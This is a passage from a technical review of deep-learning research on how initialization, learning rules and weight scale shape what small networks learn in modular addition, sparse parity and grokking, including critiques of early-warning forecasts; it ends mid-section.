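Because the Fourier transform is reversible, a single frequency is easy to edit. Ding and colleagues transformed a starting embedding, enlarged or shrank one frequency, transformed it back, and trained the network. A frequency much stronger than the others survived nearly 100% of the time, and one much weaker than average rarely survived. So the initial signal is a cause of survival. But changing the seed probably wouldn't make one frequency that much stronger than the rest, so the result doesn't imply that a frequency with a 10% advantage is nearly certain to survive.

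In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues built the initial embedding by hand, giving one randomly chosen frequency a large signal, another a fraction r of that signal, and the other 27 a signal close to zero. The strongest frequency always survived, and the second survived more often as r increased. Yet training sometimes revived frequencies that had started with almost no signal, even though two much stronger ones were available, and they did not explain why.

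Further edits show that something besides the embedding's signal also matters. The researchers first trained a network normally and noted which two frequencies ended up strongest. They then returned to the starting embedding, removed every other frequency, and trained again. The network learned the task with those two circles alone and reached a low loss sooner than the unedited network. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network struggled and ended with at least three circles. When they kept only the frequency that had ended up strongest, the network ended with four.

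Like a lottery-ticket mask, the successful edit uses information from the end of training. Comparing it with edits that keep random pairs is still informative because both leave exactly two frequencies in the embedding, so something other than the number of frequencies must make the successful pair suit the network. The embedding's waves may happen to fit the starting weights of the later layers.

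### A classifier and its base rate

Ding and colleagues also measured how fast each frequency's signal changed during the first few training steps. Weight decay made all the signals shrink, but frequencies whose signals shrank more slowly were more likely to survive. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a straight line, on the initial signal and its rate of change at step 4. It distinguished surviving from dead frequencies with 83.8% accuracy.

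That figure may be no better than a constant guess. If three of the 29 frequencies survive, a rule that always predicts "dies" is right 89.7% of the time. The rule is right 86.2% of the time if four survive and 82.8% if five do. On the full set of frequencies, the classifier would beat this rule only if more than 4.7 frequencies survived per run on average.

If the researchers balanced the data to include equal numbers of surviving and dead frequencies, a constant guess would score 50%, and 83.8% would be a strong result. The paper doesn't state the balance. It also doesn't say whether the researchers tested the classifier on runs they hadn't fitted it to, so the figure is not yet evidence of prediction on unseen seeds.

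A more useful measure would rank the 29 frequencies by initial signal before training and count how many of the top four survive. If four survive in total, four chosen at random would include 0.55 of them on average. The survival rates and the edits suggest that ranking by initial signal would do better, but they don't show by how much.

### How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

The edits suggested that whether a frequency survives depends on how well it fits the rest of the network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes that idea exact in a simpler network, with a single hidden layer and no shared embedding. Each hidden neuron has one input weight per number, which it uses for both x and y, and one output weight per possible answer. In the main experiment, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, almost all of each neuron's weight ended up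 in one frequency, and its output phase was always twice its input phase.

The doubling follows from the arithmetic. Consider one frequency k in one neuron, and write ω for 2πk/p. Let its input wave have magnitude α and phase φ, and its output wave magnitude β and phase ψ. When the inputs are x and y, the neuron receives

α cos(ωx + φ) + α cos(ωy + φ) = 2α cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

The theory assumes a quadratic activation, which means that the neuron squares what it receives. Squaring a cosine doubles its angle, so the result contains the wave cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ). The neuron then multiplies this by its output weight for each answer j, which is β cos(ωj + ψ). One of the resulting terms is proportional to

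cos(ω(x + y − j) + D), where D = 2φ − ψ

This term equals cos D at the correct answer, j = x + y. The phase gap D therefore measures how far the neuron's peak is from the correct answer. The neuron adds most to the correct answer's score when D = 0 and subtracts most when D = π.

While the weights are very small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, and training lowers the loss by raising the correct answer's score above the average. Over all possible pairs, each frequency in each neuron contributes an amount proportional to α²β cos D. Products of different frequencies average out to zero, so each frequency changes as if the others were absent. Gradient descent in very small steps increases α²β cos D at these rates:

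- rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D
- rate of change of β = pα² cos D
- rate of change of D = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The first two equations control growth. A frequency grows quickly when D is near 0, barely grows when D is ±π/2, and shrinks when D is near π. The third equation controls rotation, which moves D towards 0 by the shorter route. Growth speeds up as D approaches 0, and the resulting larger magnitudes speed up both growth and rotation.

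Gaps of 0.3 and 2π − 0.3 radians are equally far from alignment, so alignment is measured by the circular gap, the smaller of D and 2π − D. (The paper's main text misprints this definition with "max" and the third equation with a minus sign inside the bracket. The versions given here follow the proofs in its appendix, which are correct on both points.) He et al. prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest circular gap comes to dominate. The others also stay in the same order throughout.

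Take an invented neuron with three frequencies, each starting with α = β = 1 in some small unit, and with circular gaps of 0.3, 1.5 and 2.8 radians. The last column gives each frequency's output magnitude β at the moment when the leading frequency reaches 10:

| Circular gap at the start | cos D (growth) | sin D (rotation) | Later output magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
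| 2.8 | −0.94 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The first frequency starts to grow immediately. The second starts with a gap of almost a quarter turn, so it rotates quickly but grows little until the gap has narrowed. The third shrinks at first because its wave lowers the score of the correct answer, and it begins to recover only once its gap falls below a quarter turn. By then the first frequency is much larger than the other two, although all three started at the same size.

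The result depends on those equal magnitudes. If the second frequency started 25% larger in both layers, it would overtake the first despite its worse phase. In ordinary random weights, the magnitudes of different frequencies within one neuron vary by about half their average, so a rule based on the phase gap alone would often pick the wrong frequency. A good prediction needs the gap and both magnitudes, all of which researchers can measure before training. He and colleagues report that a dominant frequency typically starts with a comparatively large magnitude and a small gap. They illustrate this with one neuron's history and a map of final magnitudes for different starting values, rather than with a success rate across all 512 neurons.

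### Where the theory stops applying

The proof assumes very small initial weights, a quadratic activation, and training on all p² pairs at once. Training on all the pairs at once means their order can't affect the result, and the small weights keep neurons from influencing one another early on. Under these conditions, a neuron's own starting weights determine which frequency will dominate it. The proof does not cover networks trained on part of the data or from larger weights.

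The main experiment used ReLU, an activation that leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The quadratic theory still describes the trained network fairly well. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU in that network with squaring or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. With a linear function or a cube, it fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers. They conclude that the network relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does. However, training with a quadratic activation from the start is often unstable because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest.

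ReLU also breaks the strict separation between frequencies. In the quadratic equations, a frequency with no input magnitude can never grow, but with ReLU, a neuron that starts with only frequency k develops small amounts of 3k, 5k and other multiples. This leakage falls off with the square of the multiple. It is one possible reason Ding and colleagues saw frequencies reappear after removing them from the embedding, though nobody has tested this.

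When a network trains on only part of the dataset, the same competition happens during memorization. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the network trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. By the end of memorization, around step 2,200, the neurons already showed a leading frequency, along with noise at other frequencies. Weight decay later removed the noise as the network generalized.

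*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) looks to the distribution of the training data to explain why training produces Fourier waves at all. It points out that a network's ability to represent modular addition with these waves doesn't imply that gradient training must find them. The data can also override chance in determining which frequencies the network learns. The starting weights have the most influence when the data favour no frequency, as in *The Clock and the Pizza* and the work above, where the numbers enter the network as interchangeable symbols. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) instead used an input pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in order of strength.

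### One neuron's frequency and the network's set

Changing the seed changes which frequency dominates a given neuron, but not which frequencies appear in He and colleagues' 512-neuron network, where all 11 possible frequencies were present. If each neuron drew its frequency independently and with equal chances, each frequency would have about 47 neurons on average, and the probability that any was missing would be less than one in a billion billion. With only 20 neurons, one or two frequencies would usually be missing, so the seed would have a large effect on which ones appeared.

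*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern on a generalized form of modular addition. One frequency survives in each neuron, and the neurons divide almost evenly among all the frequencies. So there is little to predict about which frequencies such a network learns as a whole, even if each neuron's frequency could be predicted perfectly.

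A wide, even spread also makes the calculation more accurate. Each neuron adds a useful wave to the scores, along with unwanted ones. When many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, most of the unwanted waves cancel. He and colleagues show that the total score then has its highest peak at x + y, with false peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. Their hand-built networks with 128 neurons had a loss of 1.64 with one frequency and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

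Ding and colleagues' networks kept only three to five of 29 frequencies, so in these networks the seed affects which frequencies survive. The difference probably comes from the architecture and the training settings. All of their hidden neurons receive the numbers through one shared embedding, and strong weight decay penalizes keeping many circles in it. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron has its own input weights, so different neurons' frequencies don't have to share space. More circles survive in larger embeddings, which fits this explanation.

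When the seed changes which frequencies a network uses, the algorithm stays the same. If p is prime, multiplying every number by k modulo p rearranges the numbers but preserves addition, and it turns the circle of frequency 1 into the circle of frequency k. A network that uses frequencies 3, 8 and 21 is therefore doing the same calculation as one that uses 5, 11 and 26. Predicting which frequencies survive means predicting a detail of implementation, which is a finer distinction than the choice between Clock and Pizza.

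Even that choice may be a matter of implementation, as the work on the Chinese remainder theorem suggested. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining all the neurons in a learned representation together. If so, the many seeds that lead to different frequencies in modular addition may all lead to the same algorithm.

### The learning rule and the size of the circuit

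Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) show in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that the number of neurons that carry the calculation depends heavily on the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, holding back 40% of the pairs for testing.

They measure a circuit's size by the strength of the connections from each neuron to the next layer. If aⱼ is the length of neuron j's list of outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

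(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all the neurons in the layer have equally strong outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 of the 256 were nearly unused. The effective number varied little with the seed, with a standard deviation of about six in one set of three runs.

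Sager and colleagues then changed one part of the rule by rescaling the gradients at every step so that each neuron in the first hidden layer received an update signal of the same size, without changing its direction. Networks with the same starting weights and data now had about 254 effective neurons. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

Both versions passed tests for the Fourier algorithm. A formula built only from cosines of a + b − c, fitted to each network's outputs on the training pairs, classified every held-out pair correctly. A separate test, designed to distinguish Clock from Pizza networks, classified every network as Clock. But the rescaled networks relied on more frequencies. Keeping only the eight strongest of the 15 input frequencies left the ordinary network 97% accurate and the rescaled one 86% accurate. The learning rule therefore changed how many frequencies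 the networks relied on, but not the kind of algorithm they learned.

The cause is a balance between each neuron's gradient and weight decay. Adam's step size depends little on the overall size of the signal it receives, so a neuron with a weak gradient still takes a full-sized step. If the decay term is added before that step, most of the step goes into shrinking that neuron's weights. To test this explanation, Sager and colleagues rescaled only the decay term for each neuron, and the calculation spread out as it had before. When they rescaled the gradient and the decay term together, leaving their ratio unchanged, the calculation stayed concentrated.

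The starting weights also play a part. In a simplified linear model, each neuron normally grows in proportion to its current size, so early differences between neurons persist. With equal update signals, all the neurons grow by the same amount and the early differences fade. In the full network, reassigning the usual unequal signals to random neurons at every step spread the circuit over nearly the whole layer. A neuron falls out of use only if its signal is persistently weak. How far early differences between neurons persist in the finished circuit therefore depends on the learning rule.

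Circuit size affects how quickly a network learns a new task. An addition network with a concentrated circuit needed about 640 passes through the data to learn subtraction, compared with 1,540 for one with a spread-out circuit and 1,410 for a network trained from scratch. About two thirds of the advantage came from the nearly unused neurons, which were available for the new task.

In ordinary training, the network used nearly all its neurons when it first fitted the training data, and the circuit shrank during the delay before the network generalized. The circuit's size can also change after generalization. When Sager and colleagues switched a finished network to equal update signals, the calculation spread from 60% of the layer to more than 95% within 300 passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Switching a spread-out network back to the ordinary rule shrank its circuit,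 but much more slowly. After 30,000 passes, the circuit still occupied about 70% of the layer and was continuing to shrink.

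## Early signals in sparse parity and grokking

In modular addition, a network's starting weights contain every frequency, and training strengthens a few of them. Sparse parity is a simpler task, and researchers can calculate exactly which weights the first gradient step will strengthen. Each input is a list of n bits with values +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of those bits. The network has to learn from labelled examples which k bits determine the label.

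The task is hard because a partly correct set of bits predicts the label no better than chance. Suppose there are five ±1 bits and the label is x₁x₂. Over all 32 inputs, x₁, x₂ and wrong products such as x₁x₃ each match the label exactly half the time. Only the complete pair does better. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and all the wrong ones do no better than chance.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many ordinary networks learn small versions of this task anyway, usually after a long plateau in which loss and accuracy barely change. In a million runs, they saw no successes at the very start of training, when random guessing would succeed most often. This suggests that the network isn't guessing at random until it hits on the right set, although the plateau makes it look that way.

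### How the first gradient marks the relevant bits

Barak and colleagues' explanation begins with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1. Take the five-bit example with label y = x₁x₂. The neuron outputs the sum of the bits when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is active on the 16 inputs in which at least three bits are +1. Let the loss be −y times the neuron's output, which is low when the output agrees with the label. The gradient for weight i is then

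gradient for weight i = −(1/32) × (sum of y·xᵢ over the 16 active inputs)

For bit 1, y·x₁ = x₁x₂x₁ = x₂, because any bit times itself is 1. The neuron is active when most bits are positive, so x₂ is +1 on 11 active inputs and −1 on 5. For bit 3, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 on 7 active inputs and −1 on 9. By symmetry, bit 2 behaves like bit 1, and bits 4 and 5 behave like bit 3.

| Bits | Active inputs where y·xᵢ = +1 | Active inputs where y·xᵢ = −1 | Gradient |
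|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (relevant) | 11 | 5 | −0.1875 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (irrelevant) | 7 | 9 | +0.0625 |

A gradient step moves each weight against its gradient, so it raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three by a third as much. One neuron of this kind can't compute the product x₁x₂, but its first gradient shows which bits the product contains.

These numbers come from the majority function, which is +1 when most of the bits are +1 and −1 otherwise. Its Fourier coefficient for a set of bits is the average of the function times the product of those bits. With five bits, the coefficient is 0.375 for any single bit and −0.125 for any three. The gradients are half these sizes because the neuron's on/off pattern equals (1 + majority)/2. For a general k, the gradient on a relevant bit depends on a coefficient for k − 1 bits, and the gradient on an irrelevant bit depends on a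 coefficient for k + 1 bits. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the absolute values of these two gradients the Fourier gap, which here is 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125.

The gap shrinks as the number of bits, n, grows. For this starting point and an even k, it is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it in the estimated gradient takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. With k = 4, ten times as many bits require about a thousand times as many examples. With smaller batches, the network has to accumulate the same weak signal over many steps, which explains the plateau.

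In a normal network, each neuron starts with random weights and computes a weighted majority instead of a simple one, so its Fourier gap depends on its initialization. Barak and colleagues' proof that a complete network learns the task covers only starting weights of +1 and −1 and large batches. In their experiments with other starting weights, the gaps were within a small constant factor of the majority function's gap.

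They also ran part of the crossing experiment that separates initialization from data order. They started several runs from the same initial weights and gave each a different stream of random examples. The loss curves and learning times of these runs stayed close together, while runs from different initial weights varied much more. So in this setting the initial weights largely determine when the network learns, but they have much less influence on what it learns, because the task fixes which bits every successful network must find.

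### Favourable neurons and width

Barak and colleagues' main experiments used fresh examples at every step. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied the harder case of a fixed dataset, which may be too small for an average neuron's gap to stand out from the noise. Some neurons start with weights that let them learn from fewer examples, and whether a network has any such neuron depends partly on chance.

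Their clearest case is a sparse initialization, in which each neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A neuron is favourable if those s weights cover all k relevant bits. Training then has to distinguish the relevant bits only from the other s − k bits, so the number of examples needed to detect the gap scales with s^(k−1) instead of n^(k−1).

Suppose that n = 50, k = 4 and s = 10. Ignoring constant factors, a favourable neuron needs about 125 times fewer examples than one that starts with all 50 inputs. The probability that a given neuron is favourable is

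q = (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.0009

and the probability that a network of r neurons contains at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^r. That is about 9% for 100 neurons, 60% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. Edelman and colleagues therefore describe width as a parallel search, and call the favourable neurons lottery tickets, after Frankle and Carbin's subnetworks.

If one favourable neuron is enough for success, counting the favourable neurons before training would be a useful predictor for networks with 1,000 neurons, because four seeds in ten have none. With 5,000 neurons, the count would predict almost nothing, because nearly every seed has at least one, just as wide random networks tend to contain good subnetworks. Success at that width therefore doesn't need to be explained by a lucky initialization.

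Edelman and colleagues tested the effect of width by training about 200,000 networks with standard methods. The networks had 10 to 100,000 neurons and trained on 100 to a million examples. The researchers mapped the share of runs that succeeded at each combination of width and dataset size, using 50 runs per combination in one of the maps. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and learned in fewer steps. This held for ordinary dense initializations and sparse ones, although the proofs cover only the sparse ones. More data usually helped too, but it lowered the success rate in some narrower networks.

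By contrast, Barak and colleagues found that when training used fresh examples at every step, extra width soon stopped reducing the learning time. The two results are compatible because an average neuron can amplify its small gap when examples are unlimited, so the network does not need a rare favourable neuron. Favourable neurons matter most when the dataset is too small for the other neurons to learn from.

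Edelman and colleagues also changed the starting weights. Giving each neuron only two nonzero starting weights worked best in their smaller comparisons, and in wide networks this kind of initialization raised success rates and reduced the data and time needed to learn. A neuron whose two weights both fall on relevant bits has only k − 2 relevant bits left to find. But they made this change for every seed, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the number of favourable neurons predicts which runs succeed.

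### The neurons that take over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied grokking in networks of 1,000 neurons trained on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, with n = 40 and k = 3. To find which neurons mattered at a given checkpoint, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. A large share of the neurons mattered while the network was memorizing. After it generalized, six neurons were enough to preserve its predictions in three of the five runs, and eight were enough in the other two.

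Merrill and colleagues describe the transition as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that computes the parity. The neurons active during memorization grow slightly and then decay, while those that eventually form the sparse subnetwork are almost inactive at first and grow rapidly around the time of the transition.

They identified the winners from the finished network and traced them back through training. Until shortly before the transition, the winners' weights were on average no larger than those of an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, so weight size is a poor early sign of which neurons will win. The direction of the weights may be a better one. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by the same positive number doesn't change which inputs activate it, so two neurons with weights of very different sizes can have the same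 Fourier gap.

The two subnetwork sizes may reflect a difference in mechanism. Eight neurons can compute the parity of three bits if each responds to one combination of those bits, and Merrill and colleagues found a construction that uses six. They suggest, but have not confirmed, that the networks learn variants of these two constructions. If so, a feature of the starting weights might predict which one a network learns. Five runs are too few to test that, and each run's seed changed its training examples as well as its starting weights.

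### Oscillations in the early loss

Studies of grokking on other tasks have looked for early signs of it during memorization, when test accuracy is still low. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined the training loss of small transformers on arithmetic tasks and found that the loss often oscillated early in training in networks that later generalized.

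They measured the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps by filtering out the slow trend in the loss and computing the energy of what remained. They then mapped this early energy and the validation accuracy after 10,000 steps across different learning rates and weight decays, and the two maps looked similar. The first 400 steps are only 4% of the full run, so a reliable prediction from them would save a lot of computation.

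The similarity between the two maps does not yet show that oscillations reliably predict generalization. The comparison has no fixed threshold for oscillation and no count of correct and incorrect predictions on new runs. The points on the maps also differ in their training settings, so the comparison doesn't show whether oscillations can distinguish the outcomes of two runs that differ only in their random seed. Larger learning rates, for instance, can increase oscillation without producing generalization.

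The forecast predicts whether a network will generalize within the training budget, not when or with which algorithm. Notsawo and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it had not generalized by 10,000 steps, but such a run may only have been slow. One of their successful runs memorized its training data within 300 steps and did not generalize until around step 7,000.

### Progress measures

A progress measure is a quantity that changes gradually before an abrupt change in behaviour. For parity, Barak and colleagues used the largest change in any single weight since initialization. It grows steadily during the plateau, while the loss hardly moves. A researcher can compute it partway through a new run without knowing which bits are relevant. Barak and colleagues present it as evidence of hidden progress, but they don't test how well it predicts the results of training with unseen seeds.

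*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduces more specific measures for a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. In the main network, the finished Fourier circuit used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except these five, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only these five, so it measures how well the network does without the circuit.

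Both measures change steadily before test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues use them to divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The circuit forms gradually, but test accuracy stays low because the memorized solution still interferes with it. Weight decay then removes the memorized solution, and test accuracy rises suddenly at around step 10,000.

These measures show when a known circuit forms but do not forecast which circuit will form, a weakness they share with winning tickets. Nanda and colleagues read the five key frequencies off the trained network and then applied the measures to its earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, describes this as the usual procedure. For a new seed, nobody knows at step 3,000 which frequencies to keep, and the 56 possible frequencies form about 3.8 million sets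 of five. Measuring every frequency's strength during training would avoid the problem, and Ding and colleagues' work on survival suggests that the strongest early frequencies are a reasonable first guess. But that would be a different test, with its own error rate.

### Forecasts tested on new runs

Several studies from 2026 have tried to make forecasts from early signs and count how often those forecasts fail. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that a transformer gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples. They fitted a simple linear model to the changes in these probabilities within short windows of training, and raised an alarm if the linear model's error exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

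They tested the alarm on modular addition with seeds they had kept for evaluation. Their score ranked runs well, with a probability of about 0.93 that a run that grokked scored higher than one that didn't. The alarm did much worse. It went off before grokking in four of the five runs that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps ahead, but it also went off in six of the twelve that never did. So 40% of the runs that set it off grokked, compared with 29% of all runs. On another group of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and caught none of the runs that grokked.

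The runs in this test also differed in weight decay, so the alarm may partly have detected weight decay, which was known before training began. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) has a similar limitation because its comparison runs have no weight decay.

Other studies predict when grokking will occur. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fits two constants on one combination of settings, then uses them with a quantity measured early in training to predict when 46 other runs will grok. Those runs cover 14 other combinations of settings, including different learning rates, moduli and architectures. All 46 grokked, so the test does not show whether the method can identify runs that never grok.

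*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that spectral entropy, which measures roughly how many directions a network's internal representations spread over, falls before grokking. A curve fitted to this quantity explains about 54% of the variation in when grokking happens, and the study recommends treating its forecasts as uncertain by 6,000 steps either way. It also reports an average error of 4.1%, but that figure is for predictions made one step before grokking. In a network without attention, the entropy fell well below the supposed threshold for grokking, but grokking never followed.

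*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets stricter rules. A forecaster may use only the measurements so far and may give one alarm. Howe scores it on how much warning it gives while keeping its false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Howe applied these rules to 466 grokking runs, which included image classifiers trained on MNIST digits and transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

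On new seeds of the image classifier, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning, about 60% of the delay before generalization. It had no false alarms on the runs that had learned the wrong structure. But most of the warning disappeared when Howe tested the forecaster on runs in which he had intervened in training, for instance by holding the overall size of the weights fixed. The forecaster had relied on weight size, which normally changes before grokking. The initial scale of the weights can also cause or prevent the delay. A simpler signal read from the network's internal representations still gave warning after the intervention, but it was more prone to false alarms.

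On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Some runs developed all the structure that normally precedes generalization but were prevented from generalizing, and these runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their transitions. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a follow-up test showed that it mostly detected whether Howe had intervened in the run.

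Howe's best results for individual seeds concern a different change, when a transformer becomes able to continue a sequence from earlier in its input. He trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, and this ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An attention pattern that links each token to the previous one formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and seeds developed the pattern in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the seeds equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so a high correlation alone doesn't make a forecast useful.

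Howe then applied the forecasting rule unchanged to new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten on a different artificial language. The rule failed on a language in which attending to the previous token was useful on its own. It wrongly predicted that the ability would appear in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from gaining it. Requiring both the attention pattern and some improvement in copying removed these errors.

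In 80 runs under various settings, even this successful signal typically appeared only after about 84% of the training steps leading up to the new ability. By then the weights reflect thousands of batches of data as well as the initialization. The signal predicts when a known ability will appear, but not which of several alternative mechanisms the network will learn.

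## How the scale of the initial weights changes what is learned

Weight size was one of the signals that helped Howe forecast grokking. Researchers can also set the typical size of the random starting weights, called the initialization scale, by multiplying them all by the same constant. This scale can change which solution a network learns and how long the learning takes.

### Lazy and rich training

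In a model whose output is the product of two weights, the slope of the output with respect to one weight equals the other weight. If both weights start at 10, the output is 100, and raising it to 101 takes a 0.5% increase in each weight, so the slopes barely change. If both start at 0.1, the output is 0.01, and raising it by 1 takes a tenfold increase in each weight, so the slopes also grow tenfold.

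Large networks show the same contrast. With large starting weights w₀, small relative changes are enough to fit the training data, so the output for an input x stays close to a linear approximation:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) is the list of slopes at initialization, one per weight. These slopes act as fixed features of the input, which training combines but does not change. Researchers call this lazy training. With small starting weights, the slopes have to change, and the network builds new features that suit the task. This is called rich training. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats the two as opposite ends of a single scale of "richness". Greater width can also make training lazier, and *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites evidence that the relative sizes of the starting weights matter too.

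### A model with an exact answer

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out how the initial scale affects which solution is learned when many fit the training data perfectly. Their model is a linear regression in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, u² − v². Both weights start at the scale α, so every coefficient starts at zero for any α.

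Suppose there is one training example, with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. The coefficients a and b fit it whenever 2a + b = 2, which leaves infinitely many solutions. In gradient descent with very small steps, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the error, to its input and to its own current size. The weights therefore grow or shrink exponentially. If s is the error accumulated over training (up to a constant), the coefficients are

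a = α²(e^(4s) − e^(−4s)) and b = α²(e^(2s) − e^(−2s))

Training stops when s is large enough that 2a + b = 2. With a large α, a tiny s is enough. For tiny exponents these curves are almost straight lines, so a ends up about twice as large as b. With a small α, s has to become large, and since a has twice the exponent of b, a ends up much larger than b.

| Scale α | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.40 |
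| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| Towards zero | 1 | 0 |

Of all the solutions, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares and (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the same shift occurs with any number of coefficients. If training fits the data, it reaches the solution that minimizes

α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

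and βᵢ is the i-th coefficient. For small z, q grows like z², which gives the sum of squares. For large z it grows only slightly faster than |z|, which gives the sum of absolute values.

This difference determines whether the model finds a simple rule. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 inputs affect the target. Ignoring constant factors, the rich solution needs about 5 × ln 1,000 ≈ 35 examples to identify them, while the lazy solution needs about 1,000. With 100 examples, both would fit the training data, but only the rich one would predict new examples well. The rich limit can be hard to reach in practice because it may require exponentially small initial weights, whereas moderately large ones are enough for lazy training.

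### Scale and the delay before generalization

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking by increasing the scale of the initial weights. In one experiment, a student network learned to imitate a randomly initialized teacher network from 100 examples. At half the standard scale, the student generalized quickly with or without weight decay. At twice the standard scale, it failed to generalize within 100,000 steps without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized sooner with more. Larger initial weights also delayed generalization on MNIST with a training set cut to 1,000 images. The delay was less pronounced on film reviews, with initial weights six times the standard size.

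Their explanation is that solutions that generalize lie near a particular overall weight size, w_c. A network that starts with larger weights soon finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data. Weight decay of strength γ then slowly shrinks the weights from their starting size w₀, and they reach w_c after a time of about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay doubles this delay, while doubling the initial size of the weights only adds a fixed amount to it. In the teacher–student experiment, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was indeed inversely proportional to the weight decay.

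Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that large initial weights delay generalization because they make training lazy. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, and it generalizes when it later learns better ones. To separate laziness from weight size, they left the initial weights unchanged and multiplied the network's output by a constant, since a larger constant also makes training lazier. Reducing the constant removed the delay that enlarged weights had caused on MNIST, and it removed grokking from the modular-addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They also found a small network that grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay while its weights grew, so shrinking weights can't explain grokking in that network.

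Researchers still disagree about the role of weight size. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that weight size causally affects how long grokking takes, but it describes the earlier support for a critical weight size as "purely observational". It also cites contrary evidence, such as sparse subnetworks that generalize faster than dense networks with the same overall weight size.

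Kumar and colleagues identified poor alignment between the initial features and the labels as a second cause of the delay. Researchers can measure this alignment before training. When Kumar and colleagues chose labels that the initial features fitted well, the network generalized at once. With a poorer fit it grokked, and with a very poor fit it never generalized. These experiments don't show that alignment predicts the outcome for individual seeds, because they changed the task. In a wide network, the initial features also give nearly the same alignment for every seed.

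A longer delay before grokking doesn't necessarily mean that the network learns a different solution. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that larger initial weights delayed grokking, but the trained embeddings clustered around the same two values at every scale. Other experiments can't isolate the effect of scale because they changed other settings too. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), for instance, induced grokking on film and business reviews by adjusting initialization scale and weight decay together.

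### Transformers that follow a rule or copy an answer

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence that scale can change the mechanism a network learns. Its transformers read a number followed by two operation symbols and had to apply the operations in order. Operation 1 adds 5, operation 2 adds 1, operation 3 subtracts 2 and operation 4 subtracts 8.

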